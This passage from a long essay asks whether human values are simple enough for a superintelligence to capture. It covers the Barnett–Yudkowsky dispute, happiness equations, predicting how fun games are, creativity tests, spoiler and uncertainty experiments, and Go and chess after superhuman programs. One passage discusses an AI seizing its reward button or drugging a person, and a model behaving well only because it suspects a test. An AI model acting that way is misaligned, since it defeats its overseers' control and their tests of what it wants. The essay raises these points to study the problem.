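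People could choose for themselves how to reflect, but they may be torn about which method to use, and their present choice could be a mistake. If their idealised selves choose instead, the account is circular, because working out what those selves would choose already requires a method. People could also proceed in small steps. For example, a tired person could trust their rested self to decide what to do next. That seems sensible for obvious improvements, but it may soon lead to choices on which thoughtful people differ.

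Carlsmith accepts that a person's possible idealised selves might agree about a great deal. Few of them, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Where they disagree, he thinks people have to create their values partly by choosing. If so, a superintelligence could know where every path of reflection led and still be unable to say which one revealed the person's true values, because no further fact would settle the question. It might even predict which path the person would take, but some of the values it was trying to satisfy wouldn't be theirs until they took it.

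### Predicting values and holding them

Language models have made this problem more practical. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, in *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that GPT-4, then a leading model, was evidence that specifying human values is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had described someone who tries to save their mother from a burning building by wishing only for her to be further from its centre. The wish leaves out that she should be alive and unhurt, along with much else. GPT-4 usually understood such unstated conditions.

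Barnett's claim is about having a usable function that takes a description of an outcome and rates how good it is. He doesn't claim that Yudkowsky expected machines to be unable to understand people. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still not serve as such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answered when people asked, and Barnett thought its moral judgements were close to an average person's. He expected later models to do at least as well.

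This may also be how language models get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. People often write remarks like "he'll regret that in the morning", which rely on shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A model trained on this writing can learn to make the same judgements. It can draw on what people say about others like the man, so it doesn't have to derive his values from his eating.

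Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human judgements. In May 2024 he added a note to the 2007 essay to make the same point. According to the note, the essay is about how complex human values are, which matters because people would have to get a superintelligence to want what they value. A con artist can know what a victim hopes for without wanting the victim to have it.

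Barnett agrees that getting an AI to care is a separate problem, and doesn't claim that anyone has solved it. But he thinks a usable function would make it easier, because an AI's goal could then refer to human values instead of spelling them out. That goal might be as short as "do what this model would rate highly".

One commenter objected that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A language model is more practical than the stranger because a company can consult it millions of times while training another AI. Yudkowsky's more serious objection is that any such function has to exist physically. If the AI's reward comes from a person pressing a button, the AI might get more of it by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett is more hopeful that people could keep control of the judging, partly because checking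 an answer tends to be easier than producing one.

Barnett's evidence counts against the view that programmers would have to write out every detail of what people want. In a 2017 talk, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because it had been ordered to fill a cauldron, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. An assistant that asks a language model whether to flood the room has a good chance of avoiding that mistake. But a good answer is only weak evidence about what the model would do if it had the power to act on other aims. It also doesn't show that the model's judgements would stay reliable once a superintelligence searched for the outcomes the model rated highest.

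The dispute does little to weaken the capture claim, because both men expect a superintelligence to be able to predict human value judgements. Researchers can measure how accurately current models predict them. The two men disagree about how much such predictions help with building a machine whose goals match what people want.

When Barnett asked him for a prediction, Soares said he doubted that a model trained only on text from before 1990 would come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition if asked what superintelligent machines should do. He added that this test was only loosely related to the ability he cared about. A more direct test would have an AI search harder and harder for outcomes that a language model rates highly, and ask people to examine the results at length. If people still approved as the search became more powerful, Barnett's case would be much stronger. If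 the top-rated outcomes became strange or horrible, the model would have learned a measure of value that works only in familiar cases.

Testing whether a model wants what it says is good would be harder. Researchers could give it chances to gain something by acting against its own stated judgements when it believed nobody was watching. If it took them, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't want what it says is good. But a model that behaved well every time might want good outcomes, or it might want to pass tests and suspect it was being tested. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to machines too, so behaviour alone can't show which it wants. Researchers can record every number inside an artificial network, which they can't do with a brain, but they still have to work out which of those numbers represent what the model wants.

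## How much of happiness, fun and creativity present models predict

An equation with five adjustable numbers can account for roughly half of the ups and downs in how happy people feel while they gamble for small sums. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices between a sure sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they asked "How happy are you right now?" and people answered by moving a slider. The equation for happiness after round t is

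happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where each Σ adds up all the rounds j so far, and

- CR (certain reward) is the sure sum, if the person took it
- EV (expected value) is the average of the gamble's two possible results, if they gambled
- RPE (reward prediction error) is what the gamble paid minus its expected value, so it measures how pleasant or unpleasant the surprise was
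- w₀ is the person's baseline, and the other three weights set how strongly they react to each kind of event
- γ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which makes older rounds count for less.

Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the experiment in euros with 50 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average baseline was 60. A sure euro added 14 points, an expected euro 6 and a euro of pleasant surprise 15, and γ was 0.81. With those numbers, three rounds might go like this:

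| Round | What happens | Points from this round | Points left from earlier rounds | Predicted happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gambles on €0 or €1, wins €1 | 3 + 7.5 = 10.5 | 0 | 70.5 |
| 2 | Takes a sure €0.50 | 7 | 8.5 | 75.5 |
| 3 | Gambles on €0 or €1, gets nothing | 3 − 7.5 = −4.5 | 12.6 | 68.1 |

The player loses no money in the third round, but the equation predicts a drop of more than seven points. Ten rounds after the first win, just over one of the 10.5 points from that win remains.

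This fits Rutledge and colleagues' data, in which participants finished about £8.50 richer on average but no happier than they began. The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical person's happiness ratings. A phone version with 18,420 players produced the same pattern of weights.

The 47% somewhat overstates how well the equation predicts ratings, because the researchers fitted the five numbers separately to each person's ratings and then tested the equation on those same ratings. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from the first experiment to predict ratings in the others, the median was above 23%. That is impressive for such a short equation, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

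The basic result has held up well. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues got 54%. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a term for gradual drift in mood and got averages between 64% and 69% in three samples totalling 1,026 people. Among patients with mood disorders, the figure was 47%. People with more depression-specific traits also reacted less to surprises, while those with more anxiety-specific traits reacted more.

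It is less clear that this is the right equation. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues compared it with eight alternatives, and it fit best for only about a quarter of their participants. A simpler equation, with no terms for expectations or surprises, fit best for another fifth.

Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, questioned whether recent events matter most. In their model, a person's expectation is the average of everything they have received so far, which gives the earliest rounds the most influence. When rewards came at random, its typical squared error was 0.0165, against 0.0171 for the older model. The gap was wider in other versions of the task, but two formulas that disagree about which events matter most can still fit the same ratings almost equally well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a formula describes how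 happiness works.

### What counts as a reward

The equation is easy to apply to money because experimenters know how much each person received. But other experiments suggest that happiness depends more on learning than on the money itself. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. Prize sizes were random, but players could learn which car was more likely to win. Their happiness followed how surprising it was to win or lose much more closely than how surprising the payout was. If so, an unlikely win for a small prize can please someone more than a likely win for a large one.

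People also care about how others do. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that unequal results made people less happy on average, even when they got more than others. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, a person's own reward accounted for 16–20% of the variation in happiness, and a partner's reward for 5–6%. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* found that the satisfaction of doing something skilfully affected people's happiness, although it earned them nothing. In that experiment, an equation that included only the paid rewards accounted for 26% of the variation in happiness.

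Each of these findings could be added to the equation as another term, and it would still fit on a page. But someone has to decide what counts as a reward and how much reward an event contains. The equation doesn't specify how many euros a phone call from an old friend is worth, or why the same call is worth less during a football match. Schmidhuber's theory has the same gap in its term for external reward.

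The equation doesn't account for people getting used to a steady income. Taken literally, with the Belgian weights, it predicts that a sure 55 cents every round would soon be enough to push someone's happiness past the top of the scale and keep it there, which nobody should expect to happen. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people outside the laboratory keep updating what they expect, which would explain why they adapt to lasting changes.

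*Subjective functions* (2025) cites a study in which lottery winners were no happier than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. It takes the gambling results as a sign that people value pleasant surprises for their own sake. If so, a superintelligence would find it hard to keep anyone happy just by giving them things. When a person's expectations are accurate, their good and bad surprises average out to zero. To keep the average positive, the superintelligence would have to improve the person's life faster than they learned to expect, or prevent them from learning.

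People don't adapt to everything, however. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that marriage and unemployment can change people's happiness for a long time. This is hard to reconcile with a formula in which events from ten rounds ago have almost no effect on happiness.

### Why a learner might never be content

If people get used to whatever they have, it is natural to ask what use that could be. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tried to answer this with simulated learners that search a grid for food. A plain learner receives a reward of 1 at the food and 0 on an ordinary empty square. The others receive an inner reward with up to three parts:

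inner reward = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expectation) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration)

The aspiration is a fixed standard that the learner compares everything with. Suppose it is 0.95 and only the last part counts, with a weight of 1. An empty square then scores −0.95 and the food only 0.05, so the learner needs nineteen steps at the food to make up for one step on an empty square.

This discontent helps the learner find food. The plain learner has no reason to prefer a new square to one it has already found empty, since both seem worth 0, so it wanders at random until it finds the food. The discontented learner lowers its estimate of every empty square it visits and moves on to one it hasn't tried. In lives of 2,500 steps, the best discontented learner collected 2,097 units of reward on average and the best plain one collected 1,322. In lives of 5,000 steps, with the food moving every 1,250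 steps, a learner that used both expectations and aspirations collected 2,846 units and the plain one collected 840.

The aspiration has to be about right. If it is much too high, everything looks so bad that the learner explores poorly. If it is −0.1, every empty square counts as a small success, and the learner will probably never find the food.

These are simulations, so they show only that discontent can help a learner, not that evolution made people discontented for this reason. The researchers also chose the aspiration by trying many values. Calling the inner reward "happiness" is a further assumption, which Dubey and colleagues admit is simplistic. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) reuses their formula but subtracts a term for pain.

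If people do resemble these learners, the claim that human values could be trivially satisfied becomes ambiguous. More food would satisfy the discontented learner only slightly, because each unit is barely above its aspiration. Lowering the aspiration to −0.1 would satisfy it at once, even on an empty square. That would be easy, but the learner would be happy while it starved, rather like the man who stopped wanting friends once he had a friendship score.

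### Guessing how fun a game will be

A simple simulation predicts fairly well how fun people guess a game will be, even though fun seems harder to put into a formula than winning money. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), Collins, Zhang and colleagues invented 121 board games, mostly variations on tic-tac-toe. In one, the first player to get four in a row on a ten-by-ten board wins. Some allow wins only along a diagonal, and in others a player who gets three in a row loses. People read the rules and judged the games without playing them.

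The researchers' model, the Intuitive Gamer, simulates two beginners playing. It looks one step ahead and scores each possible move by how far it advances the player's own row and how far it blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. It plays about six games this way and records the results.

In a test of how well the model predicts judgments of fairness, 238 people estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. The model's estimates matched the average human answer with an R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. More sophisticated simulations did worse, including one that searched about five moves ahead, which reached 0.65 and took around 700 times as long. These results suggest that people judge a new game by imagining a few rounds of unskilled play.

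Another 246 people rated how fun each game would be. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, an earlier report on the project, give the scale, which ran from 0 for the least fun game of this kind to 100 for the most fun. The researchers then predicted the ratings from three things they could read off the simulated games:

- balance, meaning that both players have an equal chance and a draw is unlikely
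- the reward for thinking, meaning how much better the model does than someone who moves at random
- length, since people preferred longer games up to a point.

Together these gave an R² of 0.57. Simpler clues, such as board size, predicted ratings less well. Many of the favourites had ten-by-ten boards, but so did many games with below-average ratings, and the top-rated game was a five-by-five game in which getting three in a row loses.

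To judge these results, Collins and colleagues split the human raters in half and checked how well one half's averages predicted the other's. The figures were 0.82 for fairness and 0.60 for fun, so the model did almost as well as a second group of people. They treat these figures as the limit of what anyone could explain, but the true limit is probably higher, because both halves contain random error and a perfect model would have none of its own. By the standard formula, a perfect model could reach the square root of each figure, about 0.91 for fairness and 0.77 for fun. Expected fun may well depend on more than balance, thinking and length.

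The ratings are also averages over about twenty people per game, so a game that half the raters love and half can't stand gets the same average as one that everybody finds tolerable. A superintelligence choosing a game for the woman with the Rubik's Cube would need to know which half she belonged to.

The people who rated the games also hadn't played them, and people can be wrong about what they enjoy, as the study of action videos suggested. There is a little evidence that the ratings relate to how people behave when they play. Other participants played some of the games for the first time and could offer each other a draw. They turned down 59 of 142 offers, and seemed somewhat more willing to play on from a poor position if the game had been rated as fun. This finding is exploratory and based on few offers, but it concerns what people did during a game rather than what they imagined beforehand.

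### When better players make worse judges

A superintelligence would understand these games perfectly, but it might not judge them as people do. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge the same 121 games. For 78 of these, the researchers could work out the result of perfect play by both sides. People's judgements matched perfect play with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.71 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.82 for the later GPT-5. But GPT-5's judgements of fairness were further from people's than o3's were.

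This is probably because a game can be unfair in a way that beginners never discover. If the first player can always win by following a long and subtle plan, a perfect player will judge the game one-sided, but two children could play it many times and win about equally often. The researchers also found it harder to get GPT-5 to think like a beginner than to get o3 to think more like an expert.

More advanced models didn't consistently give fun ratings closer to people's, but models that reasoned in words before answering generally came closer than those that answered at once. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, nearly all of it mentioned challenge and strategy. The share that mentioned balance ranged from under half for one model to 86% for another, so the models may have disagreed about what makes a game fun.

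Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and they may be better at imagining a beginner. The result is weak evidence against the capture claim anyway, because the Intuitive Gamer can make the prediction with little compute, and a superintelligence could run a program like it. The result does show that analyzing a game is a different skill from understanding why people like it.

### Creativity

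In the same project, 484 people each rated eleven games and then invented one they thought would be fun. Many recombined rules they had just seen, but some had new ideas, such as a game won by making an L shape out of five pieces. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (Collins, Todd and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain which games people invented by combining a language model's estimate of how natural each game would seem after the examples with a fun score from the Intuitive Gamer.

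Adding the fun score improved the explanation, and the invented games tended to score higher than the original 121. This suggests that people imagine how a new game would play as well as recombining old rules. The work is preliminary. It explains tendencies across a whole collection of games, but it couldn't have predicted that a particular person would think of the L shape. It also needed a language model to supply everything people already know about what games are like, which makes the full explanation very long.

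*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared the creativity of people and models directly, using a test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the answers by how seldom the words appear in similar contexts, so "cat" and "thimble" score higher than "cat" and "dog". GPT-4 beat the average of 100,000 people, but the more creative half of them scored higher on average than any model tested. Stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking may have changed.

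A machine's high score on the test is weak evidence that creativity is simple, even though the scoring rule is short. Someone could probably also score well by taking a word from each of ten random dictionary pages. The test is useful because people who do well on it tend to do well on other creative tasks. That correlation may not hold for machines, so a machine that raised its score wouldn't necessarily have become better at writing songs.

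### Predicting choices with a very large model

In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to predict human behaviour in general. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built. It also predicted choices in some tasks unlike those in its training.

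Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall strings of 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may have learned patterns in the experiments without understanding what the participants were trying to do.

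This might not matter to someone who only wants predictions, as long as the tasks stay familiar. Centaur is modestly encouraging for the capture claim, because one system can predict many kinds of choice. It doesn't support the simplicity claim, since it takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Much of that is general knowledge of language and the world, so a description of human choices alone could be far shorter, but nobody has extracted one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also shows that predicting what people choose, as Centaur does, doesn't establish what they value.

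### What would support the simplicity claim

A convincing test would compare how well a short formula and a large model predict enjoyment. Researchers would publish the formula with all its weights before collecting any data. They would then ask new people how much they were enjoying themselves during activities as different as a card game, a hymn at a funeral and a walk with a friend. The large model would base its predictions on everything the researchers knew about each person's past. If the formula did as well without this information, that would be strong evidence that enjoyment follows a simple rule. If the large model did much better, a person's history would probably matter in ways that no short rule captures.

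The formula would have to include instructions for turning events into numbers. Otherwise the researchers could hide all the complexity in their own judgement, such as deciding that the hymn counts as a reward of 3 for the widow and 0 for the organist. None of the formulas above meets this requirement, because each covers one narrow kind of task for which the researchers had already decided what to measure.

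Using the formula to design games would be harder still. A program could search millions of possible games for the one that scores best on balance, reward for thinking and length, and people could play it for a month alongside games by good human designers. They might love it, or they might find it a well-balanced exercise in mental arithmetic and not want to play again. If people kept choosing the program's games, the formula would have captured something that causes fun as well as something that correlates with it.

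To support the claim that everything people value is simple, a formula would have to predict not only enjoyment but also choices like Yudkowsky's refusal of the discovery pill.

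## Whether learning how a pleasure works weakens it

Reading a formula that predicted everything people enjoy might change what they enjoyed. If people enjoyed pleasures less once they understood them, the devaluation claim would have some support. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments in which researchers gave people small pieces of good fortune and made some easier to understand than others.

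### Good fortune without an explanation

In one experiment, students working in a library received a card with a dollar coin attached. The card mentioned "The Smile Society" and a liking for random acts of kindness. Some cards introduced these lines with the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which added no information but made the card look like an explanation. Five minutes later, a second experimenter gave the students a short survey, and those who had seen the questions reported a less positive mood than those who had not.

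*The pleasures of uncertainty* (Wilson et al., 2005) reports similar results in two other settings. In one, people watched a shortened version of *Rudy*, a film about a man who achieves his dream of playing football for Notre Dame, and then read two different but equally cheerful accounts of his later life. The researchers told some viewers which account was true, and told the others only that one was about Rudy and the other about a teammate. After five minutes on another task, the people who didn't know were in a better mood. In the other, students read flattering messages from three students of the opposite sex, and stayed cheerful longer if they didn't know who had written which.

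People didn't expect this. When Wilson and colleagues asked for predictions, people overwhelmingly preferred the versions that made sense and tended to expect those versions to put them in a better mood.

The moods affected were fairly mild. In the film experiment, all the average ratings were between 12 and 15 on a 21-point scale, so knowing the truth about Rudy can't have lowered the average by more than three points.

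Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, propose that people attend to an event that matters to them and that they don't yet understand, react to it, explain it, and then adapt to it. Adapting means thinking about the event less often and with less feeling. In the film experiment, people who didn't know which story was true reported thinking about the stories more.

Wilson and Gilbert use "explain" to mean both finding an event's cause and working out what the event implies for one's goals and view of oneself. Suppose two students each get an A in algebra, and both attribute it to a talent for mathematics. One has always done well and soon stops thinking about the grade. The other has never done well before and has to rethink what she is capable of, so her joy lasts longer.

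This theory makes some odd predictions, which Wilson, Gilbert and their collaborators have tested. In one study, students learned that they would receive one of their two favourite gifts, such as a camera or a box of chocolates. Those who didn't know which one they would get stayed in a good mood longer than those who did, and even longer than students who knew they would get both. In another, people took a saliva test for a made-up hormone said to help people work under pressure. Among those who tested positive, people who believed the test was only 70% reliable were in a better mood than people who thought they definitely had the hormone. The less certain group also remembered less of an audiobook they heard afterwards, presumably because they were still thinking about the test.

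Uncertainty seems pleasant only when none of the possibilities is bad. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. A year after a genetic test, those with an inconclusive result were worse off than those who had learned they probably carried the gene. In lottery experiments, people became more curious but less happy as the outcome became less certain.

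Explanation may also matter less than the theory suggests. Wilson and Gilbert mention that bulls get bored with the artificial device that collects their semen, and that moving it as little as three feet cut the time they took by 84%. They think novelty has such effects because people understand new things poorly, but a bull presumably has no explanation for the device wherever it is. Some of the fading in people may also be simple habituation.

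Most of these experiments come from one group testing its own idea. The group has found the effect with films, messages, money and gifts, so it probably isn't a quirk of one set-up. Marketing researchers outside the group have also reported that uncertainty can be pleasant. Large replications by outside researchers would be more convincing than further variations on the original experiments. Research on story spoilers shows that results can depend heavily on the researchers and materials.

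### Spoilers

For *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) gave 819 students in San Diego short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie and Anton Chekhov. Each student read three stories: one as originally written, one after a separate paragraph that gave away the ending, and one with such a paragraph as its opening. The students rated each story from 1 to 10.

| Kind of story | Unspoiled | Spoiled | Effect size | Chance that a spoiled reader gives the higher rating |
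|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Mystery | 6.60 | 7.29 | 0.34 | 60% |
| Literary | 5.03 | 5.50 | 0.22 | 56% |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. The last column compares one randomly chosen reader of each version, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. If spoilers made no difference, that column would show 50%.

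The students liked mysteries a little more when they already knew who did it. Building the spoiler into the story had no effect, perhaps because readers assumed that an author who revealed so much at the start was holding something else back.

*The fluency of spoilers* (Leavitt and Christenfeld, 2013) compares several reasons why a spoiler might help. Readers who know the ending might appreciate the writing more, find the story easier to follow, or like being right about the ending. The benefit had already appeared by the middle of the story, before readers could see that they were right, and the results favoured easier reading over greater appreciation of the writing.

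Other researchers then got the opposite result. *The Effect of Spoilers on the Enjoyment of Short Stories* (Levine, Betzner and Autry, 2016) closely followed the 2011 method but used different stories and shorter, blunter spoilers. Spoilers before a story reduced enjoyment, while spoilers halfway through had no clear effect. In a separate experiment, 412 students each read one spoiled and one unspoiled story, and found the unspoiled one slightly more enjoyable, moving and suspenseful, with effect sizes of 0.15 to 0.23. But when they read short previews of other stories, they were just as keen to read the ones with spoilers as the ones without.

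Levine and Raines (2025), in *The Role of Different Spoiler Types in the Experience of Short Stories*, found that spoilers neither significantly increased nor significantly reduced enjoyment. They gave 326 students three stories with surprise endings. One had no spoiler, one came with the main events and the ending, and one came with a plausible interpretation of its theme. The interpretation is the more interesting case because readers learned what the story might be about, and their enjoyment still didn't noticeably fall.

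So neither the original finding that spoilers help nor the popular belief that they ruin stories has held up as a general rule. Their average effect is probably small, and may depend on the story and how bluntly someone gives it away. This is mild evidence against the idea that knowing more always reduces enjoyment. But a spoiler reveals a story's plot without explaining why people enjoy such stories.

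### How the feeling arises

A student who gets a free dollar coin might learn that it is hers to keep, that a charity hands out coins in the library every Friday, or what happens in her brain when an unexpected gift cheers her up. Only the last would explain the pleasure itself, so only the last bears directly on the devaluation claim.

None of these experiments gave people that kind of explanation. The spoilers and the announcements about the gifts and the hormone revealed outcomes. Viewers of *Rudy* learned which story was true. The card in the library came closest to explaining why something had happened, but it only resembled an explanation. When researchers explained an experiment to participants afterwards, they could have measured whether the next coin pleased those participants less.

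Wilson and Gilbert accept that understanding can increase enjoyment, as when someone develops expertise in wine. A novice may not be able to tell an expensive Pauillac from jug wine, but after long training the same person notices flavours of mulched leaves and pencil shavings and strongly prefers the Pauillac. Similarly, someone who rereads a novel may enjoy it more after noticing themes they had missed. Wilson and Gilbert suggest that learning has changed what these people perceive, so they have something new to react to.

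The example is plausible but isn't experimental evidence. Comparing wine experts with novices wouldn't settle the question either, because people who already love wine are more likely to train. Comparisons of musicians with other listeners, or of conjurors with their audiences, would have the same problem. Researchers would have to assign people to training at random and ask about old pleasures as well as new ones, since the expert may no longer enjoy the jug wine.

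Even a good result about wine experts would show the effect of knowing about wine, rather than of knowing how the pleasure works. A taster can learn to detect a note of pencil shavings without knowing how brains produce pleasure, just as Mark Twain learned to read the Mississippi without studying his own response to sunsets. Psychologists who study awe have mostly asked how it affects people's interest in explanations, rather than how explanations affect awe. Like wine experts' love of wine, astronomers' awe at the night sky is weak evidence, because people who feel little awe at the sky may be less likely to become astronomers.

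One set of experiments suggests how explaining a feeling might dampen it. Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009), in *The Feeling of Uncertainty Intensifies Affective Reactions*, ran four studies in which everyone had the same information about some film clips. While watching, some people repeated uncertain phrases such as "I wonder" or "I don't get it", and others repeated certain ones such as "I see" or "of course". The uncertain phrases made pleasant clips more pleasant and unpleasant clips more unpleasant. Other people rated the uncertain phrases as more negative than the certain ones, so their tone doesn't explain why they made pleasant clips more enjoyable.

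If a feeling of understanding is enough to dull a pleasure, even a poor explanation could dull it. Someone who hears that love is "just dopamine" has learned very little, but might feel there is nothing more to learn and lose some interest in love. This fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that Keats objected to the rainbow's explanation without knowing what it was. In that case, a superintelligence could also dull a pleasure just by announcing that it understood how the pleasure worked. But a full explanation could have the opposite effect if it raised new questions.

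### Shorter pleasures and lesser ones

If Wilson and Gilbert are right that people adapt to whatever they understand, this applies to misery as well as joy. They cite evidence that bereaved people recover sooner if they can make sense of the death. Nobody concludes from this that the person who died mattered less than the mourners had thought, and a shorter joy likewise doesn't show that a gift was worthless.

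Understanding a pleasure can also increase the total amount of it, even if each instance fades sooner, by making it easier to repeat. Wilson and Gilbert describe a professor who gives an unusually good lecture. The more she works out why it succeeded, the less extraordinary it will seem, but the more likely she is to give another. If understanding shortened her pleasure from ten hours to six but let her give four more such lectures, she would have thirty hours of pleasure instead of ten.

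Much of the fading may come from people turning to something else. The viewers who knew what had become of Rudy could think about their plans for the evening. Similarly, once the woman with the Rubik's Cube understood why she liked it, she might think about it less at work but still enjoy it as much when she picked it up.

People's preference for explanations is harder to interpret. A superintelligence whose only goal was to keep people cheerful might send them anonymous gifts and refuse to answer questions about them, even though most people would say they wanted to know. They may want to know partly because they wrongly expect it to improve their mood. But they may also care about the truth for its own sake, as some people who refuse the experience machine seem to. Researchers could separate these motives by telling people about the experiments and then asking again. Anyone who still wanted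 to know who had sent the coin would be giving up a little cheerfulness to learn the truth.

### An experiment that could settle it

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people who each love a particular song to three groups. One group would learn how the brain produces the pleasure of music, with examples from the song they love. Another would spend as long learning how their song was written and recorded, and the last would study something unrelated. The researchers would check that people had understood the material, then record how often they chose to play the song over the next few months and how much they enjoyed it.

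The groups would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. An effect of 0.2, similar to those in the spoiler studies, would take about 400 people per group, and an effect half that size would take about 1,600.

If enjoyment of the song fell only in the group that learned about the brain, explaining how the pleasure works would have weakened it. If enjoyment fell just as much in the group that learned about the recording, the more likely cause would be too much attention to the song. Finding no difference between the groups would be evidence against the prediction that explanation dulls pleasure. It would not be conclusive, because scientists' current account of musical pleasure is incomplete and a superintelligence's account might affect people differently.

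Researchers could then ask anyone who had lost some enjoyment whether they would like it back. A man who learns that someone paid his friend to like him probably wouldn't want a pill that restored his delight in the friendship. If the listeners did want their pleasure in the song back, the explanation would have dulled that pleasure without making them think it was worthless.

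## What happens to a pursuit once machines do it better

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. A person who wanted only to know the best move in each position would do better to use the program than to play.

People still play chess in huge numbers. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. Many of these accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many newcomers, so the figures don't show that strong programs made chess more popular. But the figures would be very surprising if a game became pointless once machines played it better.

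There is less evidence for Go. A 2016 survey by the International Go Federation found about 20 million active players, most of them in East Asia. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March of that year, so the survey gives a baseline but doesn't show whether the number of players has changed since.

Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told South Korea's Yonhap News Agency that even the number one player was no longer at the top, because there was now an opponent nobody could defeat. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean association of professionals, so AI may not have been his only reason.

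Lee Sedol said he retired from professional Go in 2019 because he could no longer be the best, even as the top-ranked human. He had been one of the few people who could realistically aim to be the best in the world. Two friends at a Go club never expected to be, and they can still have a close game however well AlphaGo plays.

### New moves in an old game

The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, a study of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen.

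To measure novelty, they looked for the first move in each game that made the sequence so far unlike any earlier game on record. This point tends to come later every year, because the record keeps growing and the easy departures run out. After 2016 it suddenly came earlier. The new moves also got better, as their estimates show when they are set against ordinary moves before AI:

| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
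|---|---|---|
| The first new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Leaving the known paths used to cost a player 0.61 points on the quality index. Afterwards it cost only 0.09.

Shin and colleagues found signs that these results came from more than memorising what the programs did. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21, so players could not have memorised the answers in those games. Shin and colleagues also quote Lee as saying that AlphaGo made him question human creativity and realise that he "must study Go more".

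*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) found that the burst of novelty was modest and short-lived in the context of four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) gives some evidence of a more lasting change. It measures how strongly different parts of a position depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained more highly interdependent positions, nearly as many as the programs do when they play each other.

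There are signs that chess players have grown more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that on one online platform, players with more experience of AI analysis used a less varied set of openings as a group. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. Anyone who loved recognising a master from the moves has lost something. But players who all study the same openings still have to find their own moves once the opening ends.

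### The dispute in mathematics

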